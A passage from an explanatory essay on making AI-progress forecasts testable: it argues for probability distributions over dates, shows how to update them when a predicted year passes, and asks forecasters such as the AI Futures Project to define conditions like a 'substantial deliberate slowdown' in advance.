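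The forecast also needs a probability distribution, which gives a chance for each period and not just a favourite year. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. Without a number, a reader can't tell whether he means 5 percent or 40, which would justify very different precautions. If one forecaster gives a single event a 60 percent chance and another gives it 40, the outcome is only slight evidence about which of them is better, so they also need to make many smaller predictions along the way.

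A forecast that assigns probabilities to different dates is the simplest to revise when a date passes. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 30 percent later or never. If 2027 passes without the event and nothing else changes, the chances become 40 percent for 2028 and 60 percent for later or never. Someone who had named only 2027 would need a new forecast, and could simply choose a date one year later. The forecaster should also decide in advance how much other evidence would count. For someone who assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon will take less time than the last, a year in which the doublings all take the same time should make the predicted date later, even though AI kept improving.

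A forecast's conditions also need to be precise. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is sensible because people might respond to the warning. But if companies pause some of their training for a few months and no superhuman researcher appears, the group could attribute this to the pause while its critics say the forecast was wrong. For the result to be informative, the group would have to specify now how long a pause counts as substantial and how much it would delay the predicted date.
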